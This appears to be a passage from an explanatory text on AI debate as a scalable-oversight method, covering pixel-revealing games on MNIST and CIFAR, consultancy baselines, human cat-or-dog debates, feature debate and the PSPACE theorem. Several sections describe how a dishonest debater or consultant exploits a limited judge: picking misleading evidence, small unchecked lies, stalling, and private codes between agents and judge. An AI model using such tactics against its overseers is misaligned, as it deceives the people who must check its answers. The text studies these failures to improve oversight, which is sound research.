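Ruzak's consultant chooses its own answer, while experiments with language models usually assign one at random. *Open consultancy* argues that letting a possibly untrustworthy AI choose can work if training makes its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. Free choice makes consultancy a tougher baseline, because even a judge who believes every consultant can score well above 50% if the truth is usually the easiest answer to support.

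What B tries to achieve depends on the scoring rule:

- Under the asymmetric rule, B names no digit and only tries to lower the judge's score for A's digit.
- Under the symmetric rule, B names a digit right after A does, and A's payoff is the judge's score for A's digit minus its score for B's.
- Under the last-B rule, the payoff is the same, but B names its digit only after all four cells are visible.

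The asymmetric rule makes criticism easy because B never has to defend an alternative, so the judge may end up with too little confidence in good answers. The symmetric rule has a worse problem: if A has named a digit that B can't beat, B's best choice is to name the same one. The payoff is then zero whatever the players reveal, so neither has any reason to show the judge useful evidence. The last-B rule avoids this because A doesn't know which digit B will name and must reveal cells that support its own digit over the others.

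One could also forbid B from repeating A's answer. Ruzak advises against this for realistic questions, where nobody can reliably tell whether two long answers really differ.

### The dial

Ruzak also added a way to control how hard the agents optimise, using quantilizers, which Taylor described in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a typical person would take, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction *q* of that distribution. With *q* = 0.1, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high, however harm is measured.

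In the image game, the trusted distribution is a random choice of cells. An agent ranks its options by how well they work on the judge and picks at random from the top *k*. If *k* is 1, the agent always plays the best move, and if *k* is as large as possible, it plays at random. Changing *k* affects only the evidence, and agent A still names the digit that scores best on average, given the evidence it expects the judge to see.

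When the dial is set to fully random, A names the digit that the judge favours on average over all 58,905 sets of cells. On MNIST this answer is right 93.53% of the time, although the judge is right only 60.59% of the time on a single random set. Averaging helps because the correct judgements agree on one digit, while the mistakes are divided among the other nine. It probably also helped the 2019 classifier, which learned from nearly random debates.

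### Results with a frozen judge

Ruzak used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Ruzak also used a "whitened" version of each, transformed so that all ten classes have the same average image and the same correlations between pixels. A simple linear classifier can do no better than chance on these versions, so the judge has to rely on subtler patterns.

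The second column of the table gives the judge's accuracy on one random set of four cells. The next three give selection accuracy with random evidence, then with consultancy and 4-turn debate at full strength. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier that sees the whole image. All debates here used the asymmetric rule.

| Images | One random set | Average over all sets | Consultancy | Debate | Whole image |
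|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.59% | 93.53% | 90.44% | 95.30% | 99.24% |
| MNIST, whitened | 57.99% | 94.73% | 71.95% | 93.32% | 99.74% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 66.66% | 79.41% | 72.59% | 79.61% | 90.51% |
| Fashion-MNIST, whitened | 55.61% | 72.50% | 50.62% | 73.56% | 97.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.30% | 49.09% | 40.86% | 47.83% | 70.88% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.04% | 44.35% | 31.53% | 40.33% | 69.62% |

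Debate beats consultancy in every row, and on ordinary MNIST it makes about half as many errors. Two-turn debates gave almost the same figures as four-turn ones. *An AI alignment research agenda based on asymmetric debate* reports nearly the same figures from an earlier run of the same game.

The gap between debate and consultancy is much larger on whitened MNIST, at 21 points, with the consultant right on only 71.95% of images. The subtler patterns the judge relies on there seem easier to exploit. But whitening transforms each class differently, so the program needs to know an image's true class to whiten it, and this may leave traces of the answer in the image. That would explain why the classifier that sees whole images does better on whitened Fashion-MNIST (97.0%) than on the original (90.5%). The gap shows what can happen when a judge is easy to exploit, but it is weak evidence of how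 common such judges are.

The 95.3% is not comparable with the 85.2% that the honest debater achieved with four pixels in 2018. A cell contains several pixels, so the judge gets more information. The 2018 measure also required the honest debater to beat each of nine lies in direct comparisons, while here the truth only has to be the best claim for A to make. Finally, the 2018 figure averages over both turn orders and relies on approximate search, whereas here A always goes first and both sides play perfectly.

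One limitation of the original game remains, at least in part. Hidden cells look black to the frozen judge, like the empty background of an ordinary digit, so revealing an empty cell gives the judge no information. A player can therefore show a gap in a digit only if the same cell also contains some ink.

### Does the opponent only protect the judge?

Ruzak explains these results by saying that B mainly stops A from exploiting the judge. Suppose one unusual set of four cells in a picture of a 5 makes the judge almost certain it is an 8. The consultant checks every set, so it finds this one and says the picture is an 8. In a 2-turn debate, A can reveal only two of the four cells, and B then has 561 pairs to choose from. A's lie works only if the judge still believes it after B reveals the most damaging pair.

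The dial results support this well. As the consultant's choice of evidence goes from random to perfect, its selection accuracy falls on all six sets of images, by between 3.1 and 22.8 points. A stronger consultant gives worse answers because it gets better at finding the judge's mistakes. Debate's accuracy at full strength is between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above its accuracy with random evidence. If the exchange between the players brought out much more information, full-strength debate should have been well above its accuracy with random evidence. When Ruzak compared each method at its best dial setting, debate led by less than one point on four of the six sets and by at most 2.9 points.

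On MNIST, debate does more than protect against misleading evidence. The error rate is 4.7% with 4-turn debate and averages 6.5% with random evidence, so debate removes more than a quarter of the errors that remain when nobody selects the evidence. With 10,000 test images, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The protection is also incomplete, since debate's accuracy on whitened CIFAR-10 is 4 percentage points below the average for random evidence.

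The judge gains less than these figures suggest. On MNIST at full strength, its own verdict is right 89.9% of the time after a 4-turn debate and 90.4% after consultancy. Half the cells in a debate come from the player arguing against A's claim, which makes the evidence harder to read but A's answer more reliable. This matters mainly if people want to watch the debate and decide for themselves, rather than use debate only for training and then take the opening answer.

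Random evidence protects the judge about as well as an opponent does, and is far easier to provide. But it works on MNIST because almost any part of a digit helps identify it. Random lines from a book will rarely answer a particular question about the book, and an average over many random excerpts could favour the wrong answer. An opponent might help the judge much more with such questions, though these experiments can't show that.

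### What changes when the judge is trained

If debate mostly makes up for a judge's weaknesses, it should help less once training has removed them. Ruzak tested this by letting the judge learn during the game. At each step, the players choose their best moves against the current judge, and the judge then adjusts towards the true label. The players search again against each updated judge but don't learn themselves.

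Exact search would have been too slow, so each method could try 1,296 sets of cells per image. Consultancy tried 1,296 random sets. In 2-turn debates, A considered 36 pairs and B considered 36 replies to each. In 4-turn debates, the players considered 6 cells at each of the four moves. The next table shows selection accuracy for judges who also saw the digits that the players had named.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, whitened |
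|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.42% | 75.46% |
| 2-turn debate, asymmetric | 93.37% | 75.36% |
| 2-turn debate, symmetric | 94.02% | 76.23% |
| 2-turn debate, last-B | 94.05% | 75.50% |
| 4-turn debate, asymmetric | 88.91% | 65.49% |
| 4-turn debate, symmetric | 88.29% | 67.50% |
| 4-turn debate, last-B | 88.78% | 66.75% |

No form of debate meaningfully beat consultancy. The largest lead in the table is 0.77 points, which means little with one trained judge per condition. The 4-turn debates did clearly worse, and Ruzak found no good explanation.

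The weaker search complicates the comparison with the frozen judge. Part of debate's lead may have vanished only because the consultant could no longer look for the most misleading evidence. Another of Ruzak's runs suggests that this isn't the main reason. On whitened Fashion-MNIST, accuracy after training rose from 73.6% to 76.6% when the consultant searched 1,296 sets instead of 324. With the frozen judge, stronger selection had cut accuracy on the same images from 72.5% to 50.6%.

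The trained judges had mostly learned to accept the digit that A named. A judge that accepted every claim would lose accuracy in training, because A could name any digit. The judge therefore has to penalise false claims that it can detect, but when it cannot tell whether a claim is false, it can do no better than accept A's digit.

When Ruzak hid the named digits from the judge, the symmetric rule failed as its design suggests it would. The players often named the same digit and then had no reason to reveal anything useful. In 2-turn debates on MNIST, player A named the right digit 93.8% of the time, but the judge was right only 58.4% of the time, slightly worse than the frozen judge on random cells. Under the asymmetric rule, the judge was right 92.3% of the time, or 87.0% if Ruzak also hid which player had revealed which cells. Knowing this clearly helped the judge, but perhaps only because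 it let the judge guess which digit A had named. When the judge could see the named digits, knowing who revealed which cells made a difference of less than one percentage point, although those judges also had a different network design.

Ruzak also tried training judges to say whether A's claim was correct, instead of which digit was in the picture, but this design failed. Selection accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance, for ten of the thirteen judges, and was at most 20.4% for the other three. Yet the judges kept improving at the task they had been given. They probably learned that they could be right by rejecting nearly every claim, which left A with no reason to prefer true ones. Asking a judge whether an answer is right can therefore create very different incentives from asking which answer is right.

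These results weaken the case for debate, but perhaps not by as much as it first appears. Training the judge required the true label of every image, and in real use there would be no such labels. Developers could train a judge on questions with known answers and hope that its skill carries over. Such a judge would probably keep some exploitable weaknesses, as would any human judge, and protection against exploitation would still be worth having. (Results from language models that train against a weaker judge are a better guide to how much.)

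### Right answers from uninformative evidence

Training a judge together with the agents risks letting them develop a private code. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with pictures of boats and islands. Sea and sky appear equally often in both kinds of picture, so neither is evidence for a boat. But if a helpful agent always reveals sea for boats and sky for islands, the judge can learn the code and classify every picture correctly.

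An opponent can break this code by revealing the sky in a picture of a boat. In the system Wäldchen and colleagues propose, the judge sees evidence from one agent at a time without knowing whether that agent is helpful or hostile, and it may answer that it doesn't know. The helpful agent then has to find evidence that really distinguishes the classes.

Debate provides less protection because the judge sees both agents' evidence together. Wäldchen and colleagues prove this with a counterexample made of number pairs. One class contains [1, 2], [3, 4] and [5, 6], the other contains [3, 2], [5, 4] and [7, 6], and both lists continue the same way. Apart from the ends of the lists, every number appears once in each class, so a single number is no evidence for either class.

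Suppose the honest agent always reveals the smaller number, and the judge always picks the pair with the larger sum among those that fit. For [3, 4], the honest agent reveals the 3. Both [3, 4] and [3, 2] fit, and the judge correctly picks [3, 4]. The liar can repeat the 3 or reveal the 4, but neither changes the verdict. If the judge had seen only the liar's 4, it would have picked [5, 4], which belongs to the other class. So the honest agent wins every debate, even though someone who didn't know this convention would learn nothing from its evidence.

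A frozen judge can't learn a code like this. Ruzak's trained judges could have learned one, but it would have been of little help to the players, because each player won when the judge accepted its digit, whether or not the digit was right. The risk is greater when researchers assign one debater to be honest and train that debater together with the judge. If the honest debater then won often, that would be poor evidence that the debaters had given good reasons.

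### Agents that learn to choose pixels

The players in all these games search for their moves. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) instead trained a model to choose which pixels to reveal to a judge that had already learned to read partly hidden digits. The model gets more reward for revealing fewer pixels. A copy of the model then gets a turn. If the copy can substantially change the judge's verdict by revealing more pixels, the copy gains and the original loses. After 400 training steps, the model revealed an average of 34.9 of the 784 pixels, and the judge was right more than 98.5% of the time.

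In one run, the model left out important pixels. The reward for changing the verdict then led it to put them back, which is roughly what an opponent in a debate is supposed to do. Hudson and colleagues also prove that no scoring rule can reliably get a single agent to reveal the important information for every possible judge. Sometimes the judge needs no information, so revealing nothing must get the top score. But then an agent can reveal nothing every time, and the judge won't know what is missing.

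This result is more encouraging for using a second agent than Ruzak's, but the task was easier. No agent argued for a false digit, and the judge could have read the whole image by itself, so the second agent saved it some attention without having to make up for a lack of ability.

Training two agents against each other can also fail. *An AI alignment research agenda based on asymmetric debate* describes a tic-tac-toe test in which two networks that trained only against each other's latest version were unstable and performed worst. The best method drew four opponents at random from the saved versions and trained against whichever did best. This fits the worry that honest debaters might forget how to answer lies they no longer encounter, though tic-tac-toe is very different from a verbal argument.

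### Evidence without arguments

The judge in these games receives only the named digits and pixels. Ruzak points out that a judge with unlimited computing power wouldn't need arguments in such a game, because it could work out what each player would say about the four cells. Arguments should help most when the judge has the evidence but can't do all the reasoning.

Ruzak tried a minimal version of this by letting the players attach a one-bit signal (0 or 1) to each cell. The signals had no fixed meaning, so the judge and the players could develop one. The players mostly used them to repeat the digit A had named, which the judge already knew. On whitened Fashion-MNIST, 2-turn debates reached 72.0% with the signals and 71.6% without them, and 4-turn debates reached 63.8% either way. Four bits can convey very little of an argument, so this failure is only weak evidence about debates in ordinary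 language.

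## What happens when people debate an image and can reveal only one pixel?

In the version of the image game that people play, the debaters can talk, and the honest one usually wins. OpenAI put it online in May 2018 alongside the debate paper. Two people look at a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which animal it shows. A third person, who can't see the photograph, decides who is right. The debaters may lie, but each can reveal only one pixel in the whole debate.

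### The rules and the green eye

The debaters speak to the judge aloud or in a text chat. They can also draw rectangles on the photograph, and the judge sees these rectangles on a blank background. One debater has to lie, and Irving and colleagues recommend choosing which one at random. They also suggest a version in which a Wikipedia page is hidden and one word can be revealed. When Michael and colleagues later ran debates about short stories, their software highlighted word-for-word quotations, which gave the judge the same sort of guaranteed evidence.

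In the example from the 2018 paper, the photograph shows a cat. Alice, who is honest, draws a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't agree that it is an eye, and he can't deny that the spot is green, because Alice could reveal the pixel. So he says the picture shows a dog playing in grass, and the green spot is a blade of grass.

Revealing the pixel now would be a waste, since it is green in both stories. Alice instead draws a thin rectangle around the spot and points out that a blade of grass would leave some green at the rectangle's top or bottom. The two stories now imply different colours in particular places, and Bob has to invent something else to explain the difference. This goes on until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel and Bob has no plausible explanation left. Alice reveals that pixel and wins.

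A debater who can reveal only one pixel can still threaten to reveal it as often as they like. Suppose Alice says that a certain pixel is orange. If it is really grey, Bob can reveal it and win immediately. If he doesn't, he has in effect conceded that she is right. Alice could describe a hundred pixels this way, and the judge could believe her about all of them without either debater revealing anything. Irving and colleagues therefore think the one-pixel limit hardly matters, and that the real limits are the length of the debate and what the judge can understand.

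The evidence that honesty wins comes from informal games at OpenAI. Irving and colleagues write that lying was extremely difficult when the players knew how to play, but they don't report the number of games or a win rate. They left formal experiments to future work. The code page for OpenAI's *Single pixel debate game* now lists it as archived.

The honest side also won under rules that favoured the liar. Irving and colleagues usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, because people find it hard to make up detailed lies fast. The limit makes the honest side's wins more impressive for human players, but the reason for it suggests that some of the honest side's advantage comes from how slowly people lie, whereas a language model can write a false description about as fast as a true one.

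### What one player noticed

One player who had won several games wrote about them in detail and became more optimistic about debate. The player's group thought that honest debaters had an advantage when everyone could talk quickly. An honest debater can point out the eyes, nose and paws immediately, while a liar has to check each statement against everything they may need to say later. The player suggested giving liars a real photograph of the other animal to describe, one that looks as similar as possible to the image being debated.

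Knowledge of animals decided some of the games. In one, the player was honestly arguing for a cat with a tortoiseshell coat, which dogs don't have, and won the point by showing where each colour was. In another, the player was the judge, and both debaters agreed on a coat colour that occurs only in dogs. The debater arguing for a cat apparently didn't know this, or they would have disputed the colour. A dishonest debater could just as easily invent a rule about coats, and revealing a pixel wouldn't disprove it.

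Revealing one pixel worked well for settling disputes about the shape of a pupil. If one debater draws a tall, narrow box around it and the other draws a square one, they must disagree about some pixel, and revealing that pixel shows who is right. Whiskers are strong evidence for a cat, but a single pale pixel could be a whisker or light reflecting off dark fur. The position of the nose could also be hard to establish. The player thought a liar could point to a patch on one black cat's chest, call it the nose and describe a chocolate Labrador.

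### Agreeing on the pixels and disputing what they mean

The player's main objection was that debaters may agree about every pixel and still disagree about what the pixels show. If one says that a dark spot is the nose and the other says it is dark fur on the chest, revealing a dark pixel there doesn't help the judge decide who is right.

This happened in a game where a debater revealed a "pupil" pixel and truthfully described it as fairly dark grey, about a quarter of full brightness. The opponent answered by revealing a neighbouring pixel that was almost black, which was a better candidate for the pupil. That worked, but it used up the opponent's only pixel. A liar can exploit this by telling many small lies, such as calling a light grey "medium grey". None of them is worth using the only pixel to refute, especially if a bigger lie may be coming.

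A drawing of an ambiguous animal caused a more basic problem. One debater thought it was a cat and the other a dog. Both believed they had been told to lie, so the first argued for dog and the second for cat. Neither had any reason to misreport a pixel, and the judge had no false statement to find.

The same could happen with serious questions. Two AI advisers might agree on all the measurements of a drug's effects on cells but disagree about whether those effects will lengthen or shorten people's lives. The judge would then need to know enough biology to assess the inference.

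People who discussed the account had several replies:

- Debaters could give exact colour values, and the judge could rule against anyone who uses vague words like "medium grey". This deals with most of the small lies, but not with disputes about noses.
- The honest debater doesn't have to prove that the opponent is lying. If telling the truth wins somewhat more often, training should still push both debaters towards it.
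- A debater can sometimes teach the judge what they need to know, for instance by pointing to the relevant page of a textbook. The person who suggested this had no solution for cases where that isn't possible.
- When the debaters themselves are unsure, they could defend probabilities instead of definite answers, though the original paper gives little idea of what such a debate would look like.

The reply about training is the strongest of these because training works on averages. But it doesn't help with subjects where a misleading inference regularly beats the correct one, since training would then reward the misleading inference.

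AI models have since played a version in which the judge can't check even one pixel. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), pairs of models that can process images debated questions on which they disagreed. A text-only model judged them from their arguments and their descriptions of the image. On these questions, the weakest debater was right 30.7% of the time by itself. The judge was right 46.5% of the time after consulting that model alone and 59.3% after its debates. The strongest debater was right 55.0% of the time by itself. The judge was right 59.9% of the time after consulting it alone and 60.5% after its debates, a gain of only 0.6 percentage points from adding an opponent.

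The judge was also a much larger model than the debaters. Each debater argued for the answer it had given, so the experiment didn't test deliberate lying. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model with a false description of the image could still mislead the judge.

### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned pixel debate into a mathematical object. Kovařík also worked on the 2019 repetition of the MNIST game. In their model, called feature debate, the world is an endless list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. A feature could be a pixel. The question asks for the value of some function *f* of these features, also between 0 and 1, and the game goes as follows:

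1. Both debaters see the whole world and name their answers, *a* and *b*, at the same time.
2. They take turns revealing one feature each, in a random order of play, until each has revealed *N*.
3. The judge works out the expected value of *f* given the revealed features. Call this the final belief, *m*.
4. The first debater receives |*m* − *b*| − |*m* − *a*|, and the second receives the negative of that. The answer closer to *m* wins.

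The judge knows how likely each possible world is and calculates correctly, but treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them. The MNIST judge, which was trained on random pixels, had much the same flaw. But *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) cites a 1996 result by Froeb and Kobayashi in which a jury that makes this mistake still reaches the right decision when both litigants produce evidence.

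Suppose each pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, and each debater can reveal one. The question is whether pixel 1 is white, and it is. Alice answers 1 and Bob answers 0. When Alice reveals pixel 1, the judge's belief that it is white rises from 0.5 to 1, and Alice receives |1 − 0| − |1 − 1| = 1. Bob can't prevent this, whoever goes first.

Now suppose the question is whether pixels 1 and 2 are both white, and again they are. The judge starts with a belief of 0.25 that both are white. Alice reveals pixel 1, which raises the belief to 0.5, and Bob reveals an irrelevant pixel. If Alice answered 1 and Bob answered 0.5, she receives |0.5 − 0.5| − |0.5 − 1| = −0.5. Alice loses with the true answer, although neither debater misreported a pixel. The best answer to give is 0.5.

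Longer questions of this kind give worse results than 0.5, which one could defend as a fair reflection of a debate that was too short. If ten pixels must all be white and each debater can reveal five, the judge ends at 1/32, or about 3%, when the correct answer is 1.

Kovařík and Carey prove that truth wins whenever the question depends on at most *N* features, because either debater can then reveal everything relevant alone. With *N* + 1 features, the average error can be 0.5 and the worst error can be 1, the largest possible. In their example for the average error, the question is whether an odd number of the *N* + 1 pixels are white, and the judge's belief stays at 0.5 until the last pixel is visible. In their example for the worst error, features can take any value from 0 to 1, and the question is whether all of them are exactly 1. The judge considers this so unlikely that the belief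 stays at 0 until the last feature is visible.

### Swinging judges and stalling liars

The odd-or-even question also produces a judge who is always confident but keeps changing sides. Suppose there are ten relevant pixels, the judge expects each to be white only 1% of the time, and all ten are white. The judge initially puts the chance of an odd number of white pixels at 9%. As the debaters reveal the pixels one by one, this rises to 92%, falls to 7%, then rises to 93%, so whoever speaks last has a huge advantage. This situation would almost never arise if the judge's expectations were accurate, but Kovařík and Carey point out that a judge with mistaken expectations might meet it often.

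A liar can also stall. Suppose the true answer holds unless an unlikely problem exists, and the problem has an equally unlikely fix. At first the two cancel out and the judge ignores both. If the liar reveals the problem, the judge's belief in the true answer drops to 0, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix. If one problem takes several turns to explain away, the liar can use up the debate with few turns of their own.

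In all of these failures, a single feature can overturn the answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule under which a debater loses for resting a claim on an argument that small errors can overturn too easily.

Kovařík and Carey suggest that if reversing the order of play changes the outcome a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. By that test, the MNIST game does much better with precommitment, which removed most of the advantage of going second. But a small difference doesn't show that a debate tracks the truth. In the example with two white pixels, the order makes no difference and the winning answer is still wrong by 0.5.

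### Where short debates work

Debate does better when each argument is a separate piece of evidence, such as the pros and cons of a used car. Each piece multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount, so the order doesn't matter and both debaters should present their strongest evidence.

Suppose the judge starts at even odds that the car is sound. One piece of evidence in its favour multiplies the odds by 4, and three others each multiply them by 2. A single piece against it divides them by 8.

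| Arguments per side | Odds that the car is sound | Judge's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 / 8 = 0.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 8 / 8 = 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 16 / 8 = 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 32 / 8 = 4 | 80% |

The full evidence supports 80%, but a short debate favours the side with one strong argument. The judge can at least tell how far the belief might still move, because good debaters start with their best evidence and each side's later arguments will be no stronger than its last one.

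A cleverer judge could also reward a side for having more evidence to choose from. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine two economists who must each submit four historical examples about minimum wages. One has 32 examples and the other has 8. The judge could announce a random ranking of all possible sets of four and favour whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The first economist can form 35,960 sets and the second can form 70, so the first would win about 99.8% of the time. This rule rewards the number of examples and ignores their quality. Heckett and Conitzer show that finding a perfect rule is computationally hard in general.

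Kovařík and Carey's other favourable case is a question where each feature matters at most half as much as the one before. Here an argument reveals only one binary digit of a feature, so the judge learns its value gradually. If *L* is the most the answer can vary, their proof limits the error to *L*(*n* + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹ after 1 + 2 + … + *n* arguments per side. With 55 arguments each, that is about 0.6% of *L*. (The simpler bound they print, *L*/2 raised to the whole-number part of √*N*, doesn't follow from the proof for very short debates.)

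### What the model leaves out

Debaters in feature debate can't make claims like "that green spot is the cat's eye". Kovařík and Carey consider such claims critical to debate's success because each one commits the debater to further claims that may turn out to be false. In their example, one debater says that a brown patch is a dog's ear, and the other says it is the collar of a white cat. Each must then describe the rest of the picture in a way that fits their claim, until they disagree about a pixel the judge can check.

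If the debaters could make claims and challenge each other's, revealing one pixel would be enough to settle whether ten pixels are all white. If Bob says that they aren't, Alice can ask him which one is black. He has to name one, and the judge checks it. Without the challenge, Alice would have to reveal all ten. The challenge works because Bob's answer implies that a particular black pixel exists. Alice has no such question to ask when the debaters agree on every pixel but disagree about whether the animal is a cat.

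## Why might a limited judge be able to check far more capable debaters?

In the example with ten pixels, Alice could settle the question by revealing one pixel, because she could ask Bob which pixel was black. Debate depends on the same thing happening in much larger disputes, where debaters who know the whole argument lead the judge to one small point that decides it. Irving and colleagues support this idea with a theorem from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. It shows that, under ideal conditions, a judge capable only of quick calculations can correctly answer questions it could never work through alone.

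### One line of argument for a whole tree

If a debate has six statements and each could be any of ten, there are a million possible debates. The judge sees only one, but the debaters chose each statement in it to win. Suppose Bob has ten possible objections to Alice's answer, and she can rebut nine of them. Bob will raise the tenth, and the judge needs to hear only that one. If Alice can instead rebut the objection Bob chooses, the judge has reason to think the other nine were no better, since Bob would have used a better one.

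This is also why one game of Go between strong players is evidence about the opening move. Irving and colleagues regard AlphaZero's self-play as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. But the strength of the evidence depends on how well both sides play. If White loses because of a blunder on move 150, the result is very weak evidence about Black's first move.

A debate can be short even when each step of the argument depends on the one before, so that there seem to be no branches to skip. If the argument has 1,000 steps, Alice states what she has established by step 500, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. They split that half the same way, and after ten rounds the judge has only one step to check.

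### P, NP and PSPACE

A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length *n*. With *n* = 100, for example, *n*³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes far longer. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, such as "A or B or not C". Checking a choice takes one pass through the list, but with n variables there are 2ⁿ choices. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published AI-discovered algorithms that are much faster than trying every choice, as the theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The algorithms' running time still grows faster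 than any polynomial.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The calculation can be very long because the computer can reuse memory. For example, a counter with only 100 digits can step through 10¹⁰⁰ values.

Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Theorists expect PSPACE to be much larger than P but haven't proved it. If the two were equal, the debate theorem would still hold, but a polynomial-time judge could solve every PSPACE problem without debaters. P versus NP also remains open after the year's AI proofs, and Fortnow writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that resolving it will need techniques AI won't find on its own.

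### The theorem

To connect these classes with debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with *H*, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and answers yes or no. The debaters have unlimited computing power. Each extra statement lets the same judge settle a harder kind of question:

| Statements | What the verdict settles | Class | Similar kind of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *H*(*q*) | P | Learning from a person's own answers |
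| 1 | There is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP | Reinforcement learning from a person's ratings |
| 2 | There is an *x* such that for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| *n*, a fixed number | There is an *x*₀ such that for every *x*₁ there is an *x*₂ …, *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, …) | ΣₙP | *n*-round games |
| Polynomial in the length of *q* | The same alternation, continued for longer | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

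Alice chooses whatever follows "there is", and Bob chooses whatever follows "for every". The holiday question fits the third row: there is a destination *x* such that, for every rival *y*, the judge prefers *x* to *y*. If the judge can compare any two destinations, Alice has to open with the best one, or Bob will name a better one and win.

The theorem covers the last row. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many steps, gives the right answer. The short proof uses the textbook result that any PSPACE problem can be turned into a formula like the one in the last row, which is true exactly when the answer is yes. Alice and Bob take turns choosing values for the formula's variables, and Alice can force a win exactly when the formula is true.

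The textbook result works by repeatedly halving the dispute. A computer with 20 bits of memory has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible states. It loops forever if it repeats a state, so any calculation that finishes takes at most that many steps. Suppose Alice claims that the computer finishes and answers yes. She writes down its state at the halfway point, and Bob says which half of the calculation is wrong. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. The number of rounds grows with the computer's memory, not its running time.

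Debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE under these rules, because a computer with polynomial memory could work out who wins by trying every line of play one after another, reusing the same memory each time.

### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the problem of counting prime numbers. Testing whether one number is prime is easy, but counting all the primes up to a very large number is hard.

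There are six primes from 0 to 15: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice says there are seven. She must then say how many are in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | Bob challenges |
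|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

The judge now has to test only whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. The judge has done four additions and tested one number, without counting any primes. If Alice had said six and given the true count for each half at every split, Bob would have had no false count to challenge, so her best opening answer is the true one.

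For all the numbers below 2⁶⁴, about 18 quintillion, the debate takes 64 rounds. The best method that Irving and colleagues knew of in 2018 would need very roughly 2³² steps, or four billion. With 128-bit numbers, the debate takes 128 rounds, but that method would need about 18 quintillion steps.

However, Bob has to know the true count in each half. If Alice hid a lie in a single place and Bob guessed at every split, he would catch it only once in 16 games with the small range and once in 2⁶⁴ games with the large one.

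### What the theorem assumes

The judge in the theorem has limited computing power but never makes a mistake. Suppose the judge correctly classifies every number from 0 to 14 but believes that 15 is prime. Alice can say there are seven primes and win every time, because each of her splits will match the judge's beliefs. If she truthfully says six, Bob can lead the judge to 15 and beat her. The judge is wrong about only one of the 16 numbers, but good debaters will always find it. The theorem therefore can't show that debate works with human judges, whose prior beliefs may be wrong in ways a debater can exploit.

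The theorem also allows a different judge for every problem, with rules that suit that problem exactly. Nobody can write such rules for an ethical question or a business decision. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They infer from the theorem that weak supervision need not, in principle, limit a strong system.

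If the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, the honest one finds every flaw. With realistic debaters, a false argument may contain a flaw that neither can find.

Randomness is a problem even for unlimited debaters. Suppose the question is how a simulation with random events is likely to turn out, and Alice reports that 100 coin flips all came up heads. The probability of this is about one in 10³⁰, but Bob can't point to a false step because any single flip could have been heads. Fixing the random numbers in advance as part of the question could avoid this, but Irving and colleagues think real agents probably couldn't learn to play that version, especially if the simulation is chaotic. Bob might be able to show that some overall measure is implausible, like the number of heads here, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such a measure always exists.

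It is also unclear whether people can follow a debate down to a simple step. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters agree that forgetful functors are unique, that left adjoints are unique, and that a certain free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, but Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that she is wrong. Alice can't deny one of the other statements instead, because she has already committed to where the proof's first mistake is.

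Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, and the unease is justified. A debater might slip in a step that only looks logical, and the judge would depend on the opponent to notice. A judge might also understand each step but lose track of a debate 100 statements long. In theory, the judge only needs to follow a few statements at a time, just as an amateur can check that each move in a Go game is legal and then read the final score. But people may make more mistakes when they judge this way.

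### Why not question a single expert?

Theorists have known since the early 1990s that a limited judge can check a single powerful, untrusted machine by asking it random questions. This method works for exactly the problems in PSPACE, so a second debater might seem unnecessary.

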